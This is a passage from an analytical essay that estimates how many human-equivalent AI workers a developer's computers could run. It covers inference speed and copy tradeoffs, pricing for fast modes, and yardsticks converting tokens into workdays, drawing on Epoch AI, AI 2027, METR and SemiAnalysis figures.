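If training ran at 40% of the chips' peak and inference at 10%, for instance, Davidson's 300,000 copies would fall to 75,000. This fourfold reduction is serious, but small compared with the million-fold spread in the table.

The DeepSeek data also provide a check on the energy figures. If the whole data centre draws 1,000 watts per chip, 2,048 chips use about 2 megawatts, so each output token took roughly 0.9 joules. In a day, those chips would produce enough tokens for about 24,000 human-equivalent workers, on tasks the model can do, if each workday takes 8 million tokens, or for 790,000 if it takes 240,000.

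### More data and reinforcement learning

DeepSeek-V3 had 400 training tokens per active parameter, 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. Developers often go well past that ratio because a smaller model is cheaper to serve, and over billions of requests the savings exceed the cost of the extra training. For a given amount of training compute and training time, using 20 times as many tokens per parameter lets the training computers run √20, or about 4.5, times as many copies. An estimate that assumes the Chinchilla ratio is therefore too low for most models that developers build to serve at scale.

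Data can't grow without limit, though. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay by Toby Ord of Oxford University, puts the unused text on the indexed web at about 30 times what a GPT-4-level model uses, and suggests that developers run short of good text long before they run out of text. If D stopped growing while models got bigger, 3D / T would stop growing too. A developer that used a cluster 100 times as large to train a model 100 times as large on the same data could run no more copies than before.

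Reinforcement learning makes D harder to interpret. In this stage the model attempts tasks, and the developer adjusts its weights to favour successful attempts. Writing an attempt takes 2N FLOP per token, and training on it takes more. The developer may discard many attempts without training on them, so no single number of training tokens describes the whole process. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) relays a report that xAI used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model as on the earlier training on text, around 10^26 FLOP.

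The 3D / T formula can go wrong here in a simple way. Suppose a developer trains on text for 60 days and then spends 60 days on reinforcement learning with the same computers. Dividing 3D by all 120 days would halve the number of copies, although the developer has exactly the same machines. It is safer to go back a step and use total training compute:

**tokens per second = C / (2 × N × T)**

C and T must cover the same stages. Reinforcement learning also gives the argument some practical support. The model writes attempts at tasks during this training, which is inference, so a developer that does this on a large scale has already been running many copies of the model on its training computers.

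### Other uses for the computers

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* objects that computers running copies can't train the next model at the same time. It guesses, very roughly, that an AI company would use 60% of its compute for customers, 30% for training and 10% for experiments. Copies doing research would have to compete with those experiments for compute, and if their ideas were no better than those of the best human researchers, it might be best to run none.

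This is a good objection to treating the count as a forecast, but it matters less if the count is only meant to show what a developer could do. On the magazine's numbers, the training computers are less than a third of the company's total, so moving some machines away from customers could support a large AI workforce without stopping training. One commenter on *Counting AGIs* goes further, arguing that the first company with AGI could outbid everyone else for rented computers because it would earn so much more from them. The post replies that long contracts would tie up some of those machines and that nobody knows how quickly the company could get more. The training computers therefore seem a sensible starting point for the count in the first weeks or months.

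### If the first human-level models need long reasoning

All these estimates shrink if a model has to write a great deal to match a person. Forethought's essay makes this argument about models that gain ability from reasoning at length instead of from more training. If a model needs 100 times as much inference compute per task as an equally able model that doesn't need the extra reasoning, the training computers can work on only 1% as many tasks at once. In Davidson's example, this would reduce 300,000 copies to the equivalent of 3,000.

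Developers have tried increases well above 100-fold. According to the essay, OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model with 10,000 times the compute of its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. Ord told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that in one case a model wrote as much text as the entire Encyclopaedia Britannica.

Ord's rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in inference compute is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training compute. A hundredfold increase in inference is then worth about 25 times as much training. The two routes to the same ability have very different effects on the number of workers:

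| Route to the same ability | Computers after training | Tasks the computers can work on at once |
|---|---|---|
| 25 times the training compute | 25 times as many | 5 times as many |
| 100 times the inference compute | The same | A hundredth as many |

The top row assumes that parameters and data grow equally and that training takes the same time. The gap in the last column is 500-fold. Part of this comes from the larger cluster, but the gap per computer is still 20-fold.

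On earlier trends, the first human-level systems would have cost much less than human labour, so a company could have run them at a profit and spent the profit on more copies. With heavy use of inference, they might cost more than the people they could replace. Ord sees this as an advantage because researchers could study such systems, and show them to political leaders, before there were enough of them to transform society.

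In a footnote to the later report, Ord adds that the change could equally mean slower workers instead of fewer. Rather than working at Amodei's 10 to 100 times human speed, they could work more slowly than humans. In either case, the amount of human-equivalent work done each day falls by the same factor. Slower workers are usually the better description when the model produces one long chain of reasoning, because the computers still run as many instances and each takes longer to finish. If the model makes many attempts in parallel, each attempt uses its own instance.

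Using 100 times as many tokens for the same job means using 100 times as many per workday, so an analyst should apply this reduction only once. The figure of 800,000 to 8 million tokens per workday comes from GPT-5's actual token use, so it already includes that model's reasoning. Dividing by that figure and then by another 100 for long reasoning would count some of the same tokens twice.

The usual reply to Ord is that the first human-level systems wouldn't stay expensive for long. A commenter on *Counting AGIs* expects such a system to be so inefficient that it could find ways to run much more efficiently within hours or days. Davidson also expected an early period when AGI would be so expensive to run that the AI workforce would be smaller than the human one. Developers also have a known way to train ability gained from reasoning into the model itself. As Ord describes, DeepMind's Go program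 AlphaGo Zero ran its model thousands of times to search many moves ahead, trained the model to reach similar conclusions without the search, and repeated the process. A language model that learned from its own long reasoning could similarly come to need less of it.

Prices support this reply's claim that the penalty would shrink, but not that it would shrink so quickly. In Roodman and Bye's data, the cost of a given score falls about 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches it, and 13-fold a year on average. At those rates, a 100-fold penalty would last between 13 and 22 months. At the 4.7-fold rate for older levels of performance, it would last three years. AI researchers might speed this up, but if the penalty is 100-fold, few of them could run at first.

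## Trading the number of copies against their speed

The number of copies a data centre can run depends on how fast each copy works. The operator can use the same chips to run many slow copies or a few fast ones, and this choice also changes how much text the chips produce in total.

### What limits copies and what limits speed

The weights and every request's KV cache have to fit in memory, so memory size limits the number of copies. The chip reads all of them at each decode step, so memory bandwidth limits the copies' speed. For one chip, or a group of chips that shares one set of weights:

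**maximum copies = (memory − weights) / cache per copy**

**steps per second = bandwidth / (weights + batch size × cache per copy)**

Each copy normally gets one token per step, so the second formula also gives each copy's speed in tokens per second. Multiplying that speed by the batch size gives the total output.

A chip whose memory is full has to read all of it at every step. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, calculates that an H100 takes about 24 milliseconds to read its 80 gigabytes, which allows about 41 steps per second. To run copies faster than that, an operator has to leave some of the memory empty or use chips with more bandwidth per gigabyte of memory.

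The formula leaves out the time chips spend on arithmetic and on exchanging results. It also overstates how much of its weights a mixture-of-experts model reads for a small batch. If each token uses one expert in 32, the model reads about 27% of the expert weights for a batch of 10 and 96% for a batch of 100, by Erdil's formula.

### A worked example with 1,000 chips

AI 2027 applies this reasoning to 1,000 hypothetical inference chips from 2027, each with 17.8 terabytes of memory and a memory bandwidth of 720 terabytes per second. Each "chip" would contain as much silicon as 60 H100s, so it is closer to a rack than to a single chip. A GB300 rack already has about 20 terabytes of memory and, if its 72 chips match the B200's bandwidth, can read from it at 576 terabytes per second.

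The model in the example has 10 trillion parameters, which take up 5 terabytes at 4 bits each. With 1.8 terabytes set aside for other uses, each chip has 11 terabytes left for caches. That is enough for 440 copies per chip at 25 gigabytes each, or 440,000 copies in all. Each step reads 16 terabytes, so each copy writes 45 tokens per second.

At the other extreme, ten chips share one set of weights and serve only ten copies. Together the chips can read 7,200 terabytes per second, and each step reads about 5.3 terabytes, so each copy writes about 1,350 tokens per second. The 1,000 chips form 100 of these groups and run 1,000 copies.

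The table adds two cases in between. Its energy figures use AI 2027's projection of 550 watts of data-centre power per H100-equivalent in 2027, or 55 megawatts for the 1,000 chips. They assume the same power draw in every case.

| Arrangement | Copies | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, total | Power per copy | Joules per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 440 copies per chip | 440,000 | 45 | 19.8 million | 125 W | 2.8 |
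| 200 copies per chip | 200,000 | 72 | 14.4 million | 275 W | 3.8 |
| 50 copies per chip | 50,000 | 115 | 5.8 million | 1,100 W | 9.5 |
| 10 copies per ten chips | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million | 55,000 W | 41 |

The fastest copies are 30 times as fast as the slowest, but their total output is only about one-fifteenth as large. Smaller increases in speed can reduce output much less. Going from 440 copies per chip to 200 makes each copy 60% faster and lowers total output by 27%. With 440 copies, most of the data the chip reads is the copies' caches, so running fewer copies leaves it much less to read.

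When agents have long histories, reading their caches often takes longer than reading the model's weights. Erdil gives the example of Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters. Its weights take up 244 gigabytes, and each request with 100,000 tokens of context needs a 36-gigabyte cache, so a batch of more than about seven requests passes that point. Larger batches then slow every copy down and add little output.

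### Checking the cache and the links

The figure of 25 gigabytes per copy depends on compression. The model in the example has 250 layers, each of which handles a token as a list of 50,000 numbers, and each copy has 20,000 tokens of context. Storing a key and a value for every token in every layer, at half a byte per number, takes:

**20,000 × 50,000 × 250 × 2 × 0.5 bytes = 250 gigabytes**

At that size, a chip could hold only 44 copies. AI 2027 divides the size by ten to allow for grouped-query attention, in which several parts of the attention mechanism share one set of keys and values.

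Tenfold compression of the key-value cache is a modest assumption. In Mistral Large 2, 12 attention heads share each set of keys and values, which makes the cache a twelfth of the size it would be if each head had its own. DeepSeek-V3 uses a different method and stores about 60 kilobytes per token, a sixth as much as Mistral Large 2, although it is a much larger model.

The assumed context, however, is too short for today's agents. Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026), in *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please*, report a median of about 96,000 tokens per request across some 432,000 requests from programming agents. With AI 2027's compression, contexts that long would cut the number of copies per chip from 440 to 91. Compression as good as DeepSeek's could make up for this, so 440 is still plausible.

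The speed of 1,350 tokens per second is harder to defend, because AI 2027 assumes that communication between the ten chips causes no delay. Erdil finds that such delays limit speed more than memory bandwidth does when texts are short. Chips that share a model must combine their results two to four times per layer, and each exchange between Nvidia chips takes at least 6.8 microseconds. For 250 layers, that adds up to 3.4 to 6.8 milliseconds per step. Even if reading memory took no time, the model could do only about 150 to 290 steps per second.

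Adding more chips doesn't solve this, because exchanging data among more chips takes longer. Erdil estimates that H100s could serve Llama 3.1 405B at no more than about 122 tokens per second, however much the operator paid, and that reaching this speed would take 48 chips. As a rule of thumb, the top speed of a dense model falls with the square root of its size, so a model 100 times as large is about ten times slower. The rule fits published speeds well for models from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters.

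### The forecast for 2027

AI 2027 expects a leading company to choose a point between the two extremes. In early 2027, the company uses 6% of its compute, or 4,000 of the hypothetical chips, to run 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second. By the end of the year it has 10,000 chips and a model of 2 trillion parameters, and it runs 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second. (The forecast's summary gives a higher figure, about 1 million copies at 500 words per second.)

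The formula reproduces the first result if four chips share each set of weights and serve 300 copies. They read 12.5 terabytes per step at 2,880 terabytes per second, which gives 230 steps per second. This is five times the speed of the slowest arrangement with only 13% less output, but the tradeoff is this favorable only because the formula assumes communication takes no time. Including Erdil's delays lowers the speed to 90 to 130 steps per second. Speculative decoding, which can double the speed in Erdil's model, would raise it to 180 to 260 tokens per second. The forecast's 230 is therefore optimistic but achievable.

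These numbers come from AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI research speeds up dramatically. It describes its breakdown of how a company would use its compute, including the 6%, as a best guess rather than an informed forecast.

AI 2027's estimate of model size now looks too large. It started from an estimated 200 billion active parameters for OpenAI's GPT-4o and multiplied by the square root of a thousandfold increase in training compute, which gives 6.3 trillion, then rounded up to 10 trillion. The 10 trillion figure is in "dense-equivalent" parameters, a measure of running cost. On this measure, a mixture-of-experts model with 20 trillion parameters, 2.5 trillion of them active, counts as 10 trillion. Xie and colleagues cite Elon Musk's statement that Anthropic's Opus has 5 trillion parameters in total, or about 2.5 trillion dense-equivalent by the same conversion.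 SemiAnalysis has suggested an even smaller size for Anthropic's largest models, and neither figure is official. A smaller model would allow more copies, faster copies or both.

The compute assumption is harder to check because companies rarely publish their total number of chips. AI 2027 projects that the leading company will average 4 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 7 million in early 2027, ten times Epoch AI's estimate for the New Carlisle data centre. But the 300,000 copies need only a small part of that. About 5,000 GB300 racks would match the bandwidth of the 4,000 hypothetical chips. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, the racks would draw about 0.7 gigawatts, less than New Carlisle does. A company with much less compute than AI 2027 projected could run this workforce by giving it a larger share of that compute.

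### What speed costs in 2026

AI companies now sell the same model at several speeds. When Anthropic launched a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Willison (2026) reported that it was 2.5 times as fast and cost six times as much. Xie and colleagues measured about 40 tokens per second for the standard service and over 100 for fast mode at first, though fast mode had slowed to about 70 by May. By November, Anthropic's *Fast mode* listed Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 at only twice the standard price for up to 2.5 times the speed.

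OpenAI sells a wider range of speeds. On its price list, *Flagship models*, Fast costs twice as much as Standard and Ultrafast six times as much, with a temporary discount on the newest models. Background jobs that can wait up to eight hours cost 40% less than Standard, and the lowest rate on the list is half of Standard. From March 2027, a million output tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra will cost $20 to $240, depending on the service. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) reports that Ultrafast runs the earlier GPT-6 Astra at up to eight times the Standard speed on ordinary Blackwell chips.

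If prices were proportional to chip use, an Ultrafast copy would take up 48 times as much hardware as a Standard one, since it produces eight times as many tokens and each costs six times as much. For Anthropic's current fast mode, the ratio would be five. But prices also include profit. Xie and colleagues believe that the Opus 4.6 fast mode was Anthropic's highest-margin product, and the later price cut, from six times the standard price to twice, supports their view.

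A direct measurement shows a steeper trade-off than Anthropic's prices imply. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites tests by Zhuang and colleagues on Nvidia's older A800 chips, in which serving 8 requests at once instead of 48 raised the cost per token 2.6-fold. Total output fell by the same factor, but one-sixth as many requests shared it, so each ran 2.3 times as fast.

Companies also limit how much fast output they sell. Anthropic sets a separate rate limit for fast mode and does not offer it for batch jobs. Anthropic's fast mode generates tokens faster but does little to shorten the wait before the first one, so an agent that reads a long new file gains less from it. OpenAI does not guarantee a particular speed for GPT-6 Astra in Fast mode, according to its *Fast mode FAQ*.

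Specialised chips are faster still. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a limited service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens per second, 14 times the Standard speed. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* reports 981 tokens per second for Kimi K2.6. Large models can therefore run at well over AI 2027's 230 tokens per second, though even 230 is four or five times the usual speed of services such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus.

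These chips can serve few copies because they have little memory. Xie and colleagues estimate that 24 Cerebras systems cost about as much as five GB300 racks, but the Cerebras systems have about 1 terabyte of fast memory in total, compared with 100 terabytes for the five racks. In May 2026, Cerebras's public service accepted at most 128,000 tokens of context, and almost half of the agent requests Xie and colleagues collected were longer than that.

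### When a few fast copies are worth more

Customers will pay a lot for speed. Erdil found that the speeds providers chose in 2024 made sense if customers valued a token in proportion to roughly the cube of its speed, so that doubling the speed made the token about eight times as valuable. In April 2026, SemiAnalysis spent 80% of its AI budget on Opus 4.6 in fast mode. But this demand comes largely from people waiting for an answer, so it is weak evidence about the best speed for agents that work alone.

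For those agents, the best speed depends on how much of the work can happen in parallel. Suppose a project needs T tokens in total, and its longest chain of steps that must happen in order takes L tokens. Then:

**shortest possible time = the larger of T / total output and L / speed of one copy**

In the 1,000-chip example, a project of 20 billion tokens whose longest chain is 10 million would take the 440,000 slow copies at least 62 hours, because one copy has to work through the whole chain at 45 tokens per second. The 1,000 fast copies could finish in about 4 hours. If the project needed 10 trillion tokens with the same chain, the slow copies could finish in 6 days and the fast ones in 86 days.

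The two arrangements take equally long when T is 30,000 times L. So the slow copies finish first if the project can keep more than about 30,000 workers busy on average, and otherwise the fast copies do. Research on one difficult idea probably can't keep that many busy, but checking millions of files for bugs could. AI 2027 predicts that companies will favour speed more from 2028, as extra copies add less to research.

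Time spent waiting for tools and experiments reduces the value of speed. If a copy spends a fraction f of its time writing and the rest waiting, making it s times as fast speeds up the whole job by:

**overall speed-up = 1 / (f / s + 1 − f)**

Suppose an agent writes code for a minute at 45 tokens per second and then waits a minute for a test. At 1,350 tokens per second, the writing takes 2 seconds, and the full cycle takes 62 seconds instead of 120. The agent writes 30 times as fast but completes less than twice as many cycles in the same time. If the test takes ten minutes, the agent completes only about 10% more cycles.

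While an agent waits for a test to finish, the chips can serve other agents. To keep ten fast copies writing at all times with one-minute tests, an operator would need about 310 agents, nearly all of them waiting. The waiting agents' caches would take up memory, and the tests would have to run on separate computers.

OpenAI reports that its researchers often start experiments overnight and read the results in the morning, and it expects Ultrafast to allow several rounds in a working day. That is plausible if most of the delay comes from the model's writing and analysis, but Ultrafast would not shorten an eight-hour training run. Anthropic recommends standard speed for long autonomous tasks, and OpenAI advises customers against using Fast mode for large background jobs.

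## How many tokens equal a day of human work

Estimates of how many tokens equal a day of human work range from about 33,000 to almost 30 billion. This is the most uncertain input to the count of AI workers, though some of the disagreement is only because analysts count different tokens.

### Thinking, reading and typing speeds

The simplest yardstick assumes that a token from a model is worth the same as a token of human thought. This is the basis of Epoch AI's workday of 240,000 tokens (243,000 before rounding). The table compares it with other paces:

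| Pace | Tokens in eight hours |
|---|---|
| Average typing, 52 words per minute | 33,000 |
| Aschenbrenner's inner monologue, 100 tokens per minute | 48,000 |
| Average reading, 238 words per minute | 152,000 |
| Epoch AI's thinking speed, 380 words per minute | 243,000 |
| Davidson's allowance, 10 tokens per second | 288,000 |

The highest figure is nine times the lowest, but that spread is a smaller problem than the assumption that a model's token does as much work as a person's. People don't do all their thinking in words, and a model may need many more tokens than a person for one job and far fewer for another. Epoch AI gives the example of translation, where GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest. The method also gives the same answer for every model, so it doesn't account for improvements in how efficiently models use tokens.

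### Software tasks with known human times

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has a collection of software tasks with estimates of how long each takes a skilled person. On these tasks, GPT-5 typically uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens for each hour of human work, which gives Epoch AI's higher figure of 0.8 to 8 million tokens per eight-hour workday.

The 2026 LessWrong post *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting...* uses METR's public data to find that GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29. METR's data give only a total token count for each run, so the post prices every token at the average of the input and output prices. At GPT-5's launch prices of $1.25 and $10 per million, that average is $5.63, so $1.29 buys about 230,000 tokens. An eight-hour workday would then take 0.9 to 1.8 million tokens, which is towards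 the lower end of Epoch AI's range.

The human times in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also have a weakness, because the tasks are self-contained and the times are for people with little prior knowledge of the particular problem. Someone who already knew the code might finish an "hour-long" task in 20 minutes, so an hour of that person's work would match three times as many tokens.

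Human time is also a poor guide to how many tokens a single task will take. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 real software problems, four times each, and compared token use with experts' estimates of how long a developer would need. The rank correlation was 0.32, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. About 7% of the problems rated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. A tokens-per-workday figure can still hold as an average over many tasks, but it may change a lot if the mix of tasks changes.

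### Records from agents at work

Companies that use agents every day have more direct data. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) describes how SemiAnalysis used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn spreadsheets into dashboards, build financial models and analyse company earnings, and compares the token bills with the cost of human labour. On a rough reading, its examples suggest that eight hours of analyst work costs $7 to $30 in tokens.

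SemiAnalysis estimates that Opus 4.7 cost it $0.99 per million tokens on average, so a workday took about 7 to 30 million tokens. The average was well below the list prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens because SemiAnalysis's agents read about 300 tokens for each one they wrote, and more than 90% of the input came from the cache at $0.50 per million. Those prices give an average of $0.99 if the cache supplied 91% of the input. Another LessWrong post, *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, estimates an average of $1.20 to $1.90 for recent Opus models, which would lower the range to about 4 to 25 million tokens.

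A 2026 model of AI's electricity demand originally used a figure of about 140 million tokens per workday. Its author cut the central figure to around 10 million after seeing these records.

The examples are probably more favourable than SemiAnalysis's average use. The company reports just under 5 billion tokens per employee per month, or nearly 240 million per working day. If a day of human work takes 7 to 30 million tokens, each employee would be getting the work of 8 to 34 extra analysts, which seems implausibly high. Some of those tokens probably went on failed attempts, or on work that nobody would have paid a person to do.

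### Comparison with the brain

A much older approach compares computing power with the human brain. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith judged it "more likely than not" that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to match the brain's abilities. His main method gave a range of 10^13 to 10^17.

A brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second would perform 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP in an eight-hour workday. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so the brain's workday would take as much computation as 48 to 290 million GPT-5 tokens. At 10^17 FLOP per second, it would take as much as 5 to 29 billion tokens.

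This yardstick doesn't depend on how current models work, so it is attractive for forecasting future systems. But Carlsmith's figure covers everything a brain can do, and it assumes the right software, which he thinks may be very hard to create. A model doing a narrower job may need much less computation. At 1 million tokens per workday, GPT-5 matches a person on METR's tasks using between 1/300 and 1/50 of the brain's estimated computation.

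### The same supply under each yardstick

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 processed about 19 trillion tokens a day in autumn 2025, and that OpenAI had enough computing power for about 10^25 FLOP of inference a day. The table divides the token figure by each of the first five yardsticks and the FLOP figure by each of the last two.

| Yardstick | Amount per workday | Human-equivalent workers |
|---|---|---|
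| Typing speed | 33,000 tokens | 570 million |
| Epoch AI's thinking speed | 240,000 tokens | 79 million |
| GPT-5 on METR's tasks | 0.8 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Opus 4.7 at SemiAnalysis | 7 to 30 million tokens | 0.6 to 2.7 million |
| Original figure in the electricity model | 140 million tokens | 140,000 |
| Brain, Carlsmith's central figure | 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP | 350,000 |
| Brain, Carlsmith's range | 2.9 × 10^17 to 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP | 3,500 to 35 million |

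Epoch AI gets about 100,000 workers from its own brain comparison because it assumes each works 24 hours a day. Its main estimate combines thinking speed with the METR tasks.

### Which tokens to count

The Opus 4.7 row is misleading, because most of SemiAnalysis's tokens are cached input and most of Epoch AI's 19 trillion probably are not. With 300 input tokens per output token and 91% of the input from the cache, a workday of 15 million tokens contains:

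- 13.6 million cached input tokens
- 1.35 million new input tokens
- 50,000 output tokens

Epoch AI reached its figure of 19 trillion tokens partly by dividing computing power by the FLOP needed per token. That method includes output and new input, but not cached input, which the model doesn't process again. Without cached input, SemiAnalysis's 7 to 30 million tokens per workday fall to 0.7 to 2.8 million, and the same supply supports 7 to 29 million workers. That range largely overlaps with the METR row. The agreement is encouraging because the two sets of tasks are different, although METR's totals may not treat repeated input in the same way.

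Counting only the output tokens in the same records would give 23,000 to 100,000 tokens per workday, even fewer than Epoch AI's figure for human thought. Dividing 19 trillion by that range would give 190 to 820 million workers, about 300 times as many as in the table.

Output tokens are still the better basis for a count that starts from electricity, because the earlier estimate of nearly 8 joules per output token for DeepSeek V4 Pro already includes the energy for the input. That estimate is for the AgentX programming sessions, which have about 320 input tokens per output token, close to SemiAnalysis's ratio. At 8 joules per output token, a workday with 50,000 output tokens would take about 400,000 joules, or 0.11 kilowatt-hours, though Opus 4.7 may well use more energy per token than DeepSeek's model. Multiplying 8 joules by all 15 million tokens would give 33 kilowatt-hours, which is too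 high because it counts the input energy again for every input token.

### Attempts and accepted results

A person's workday includes mistakes and corrections, so a fair comparison has to include the AI's failed attempts. If an agent tries again after each failure, and each attempt succeeds with probability p:

**tokens per accepted result = tokens in a success + tokens in a failure × (1 − p) / p**

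Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful attempt takes 0.5 million tokens and a failed one takes 1.5 million. Each accepted result then takes 2 million tokens on average at a 50% success rate, and about 0.67 million at 90%. METR (2026) describes a simpler version, the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. Both versions assume that someone can recognise a failure and that another attempt has the same chance of success. Neither works for a task that the model always fails.

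Failed attempts can use many more tokens than successful ones. Bai and colleagues compared 230 problems that all eight models solved with 100 that none solved. GPT-5 used less than half a million extra tokens on the unsolved problems, while Kimi K2 used about 2 million. The researchers suggest that models can't reliably tell when to give up.

An agent's token limit can be much higher than the number of tokens it usually uses. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) allowed models 5 to 100 million tokens per attempt, depending on the test. Newer models gained more from high limits, mostly because they solved harder problems, and more reliably. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had about a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people 2 hours and 42 minutes. If reaching that level required a limit of, say, 30 million tokens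 per task, dividing the limit by the task length would give 89 million tokens per eight-hour workday. That figure would overstate typical use, because most successful runs would stop well short of the limit.

Whether AI labour is becoming more expensive is disputed, mainly because budget limits can be confused with actual spending. Ord divided the budget a model needed to reach its longest tasks by the length of those tasks, and found moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. The LessWrong analysis of METR's data argues that this budget has to cover the most expensive successes, which come from tasks much longer than the task length Ord divided by. For GPT-5, Ord's method requires a budget of more than $10, although the median successful task cost $1.29. The analysis finds that models complete tasks near the limit of their ability for about 3% of the human cost, with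 no upward trend.

The objection to Ord's method seems correct, because counting workers requires average spending. But the 3% figure covers only successful runs, and models tend to succeed on tasks that are cheap for them. Including failed runs noticeably raised the cost for some of OpenAI's early reasoning models but changed it little for most others.

### Longer tasks and different models

An eight-hour task can take far more tokens than eight one-hour tasks. An agent reads its whole history again at every turn, so if each of n turns adds a tokens:

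**total input = a × n × (n + 1) / 2**

An agent that adds 3,000 tokens per turn reads 2.5 million tokens over 40 turns. Eight such sessions use about 20 million, while a single session of 320 turns uses 154 million, although the agent writes the same amount. Agents can limit this growth by summarising their earlier work. McFadyen and colleagues had models do so whenever the context passed 130,000 tokens. If the summaries were short, that would hold the long session to about 21 million, close to the total for the eight short ones. Even without summaries, most of the extra input would come from the cache, so energy use would rise much less than the token count.

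Research can take even more tokens. *AIM* (2026) tested automated research agents on ten tasks. On one task, the AIM agent averaged 370 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens per run, while an agent called Arbor used 19 million input tokens and 0.25 million output tokens. *AIM* presents this as a trade-off between token use and the quality of the result. Nobody can convert these totals into workdays without human times for the same tasks, but figures from ordinary programming may be far too low for research.

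The number of tokens also depends on the model. On the same problems, Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5, and the gap remained on the problems that every model solved. The less efficient models repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. Using more tokens didn't reliably improve results, since accuracy levelled off after the cheaper runs. SemiAnalysis' *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* reports that Claude Mythos costs five times as much per token as Opus but needs fewer tokens for the same problem.

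The amount of text in a token can change between models. The Decoder's *First token counts reveal Opus 4.7 costs significantly more than 4.6* reports Anthropic's guidance that Opus 4.7 uses up to 1.35 times as many tokens as Opus 4.6 for the same content. A workday figure measured on Opus 4.6 could therefore be a quarter too low for Opus 4.7, even if both models did the work in the same way.

### Work that doesn't come in human-sized units

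Many analysts object to converting tokens into days of human work. A model may do one task for a hundredth of what a person costs and fail another at any price, so an average wouldn't describe either task. METR's comparison of ways to measure ability supports this objection. On most tasks today, agents do better than people when both have small budgets, but people do better when both have large ones. If an agent can reach a certain score for $10 and a person needs $200, the agent costs one-twentieth as much, but there is no meaningful cost ratio for a higher score that the agent can't reach.

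One alternative in METR's review is to assign each task to the cheapest model or person that can do it. Another is to compare model and human costs at a fixed standard of quality, which still works when models outperform people at every budget. These measures are better for deciding what to automate, but they require cost data for every kind of task, and little such data exists. Estimating electricity demand or research capacity still requires some conversion rate between tokens and work. Human-equivalent workers are a reasonable unit if the analyst specifies which tasks they can do.

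Adding up human-equivalent workers can badly overstate output when AI can do only some of the tasks in a job. Suppose a job consists of ten equally long tasks, and AI can do nine of them. An employee still has to do the tenth, so a company with one employee and 1,000 human-equivalent AI workers could finish at most ten times as many jobs as the employee alone, even if it added another 1,000 AI workers.

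## Estimates of the AI workforce, and how much of it is used

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had enough computers to supply about 7 million human-equivalent workers for the tasks its models could do, with a 90% interval of 400,000 to around 300 million. OpenAI has added many chips since then, but in August 2026 its research organisation was running only about one agent per researcher around the clock.

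### From OpenAI's chips to 7 million workers

Working from press reports, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used 44% of them, or roughly 480,000, for inference. At their 8-bit peak, these could do about 8 × 10^25 FLOP a day, or around 10^25 after allowing for 5% to 30% utilisation. At 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token for GPT-5, that is enough for 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day, which Epoch AI gives as 10 to 100 trillion.

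The number of messages people send provides a second estimate. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, 5.8 times as many as a year earlier, and at that growth rate it would have reached about 4 billion by September. Epoch AI guessed that an average message involves 4,000 tokens. It also guessed that use through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets other companies' software call the models, adds a quarter:

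**4 billion × 4,000 × 1.25 = 20 trillion tokens a day**

The two results agree, but the chip-based range is so wide that any average message length from 2,000 to 20,000 tokens would have fitted it. Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. Google's models processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or about 32 trillion a day, so 19 trillion is at least believable for a company of OpenAI's size. Google's volume has since grown to the 1.2 billion tokens per second mentioned earlier, or about 104 trillion a day.

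Epoch AI converted tokens into workers by blending the thinking-speed and METR yardsticks from the previous section. Its median estimate of 7 million workers implies 2.7 million tokens per worker per workday. The top of the final interval is 750 times the bottom, and much of that spread comes from this conversion. By comparison, the interval for OpenAI's total chips runs only from 800,000 to 1.4 million.

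Epoch AI mistakenly describes the 100,000 workers from its brain comparison as around 500 times fewer than the estimated 7 million, when the correct ratio is 70.

Seven million is more than three times the 2.1 million staff of the world's largest employer, but a tiny fraction of the billions of people who work.

### OpenAI and its rivals since then

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has better data because OpenAI disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres, which grew from 0.2 GW in December 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW by December 2025. Epoch AI converted these figures into 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million H100-equivalents. Computing power grew faster than electrical capacity over the two years (17-fold compared with 9.5-fold) because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt.

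OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and research. Half of 1.74 million H100-equivalents is 870,000, which is 1.8 times the figure in the October estimate. If nothing else changed, OpenAI could process about 34 trillion tokens a day by December 2025, enough for 13 million AI workers.

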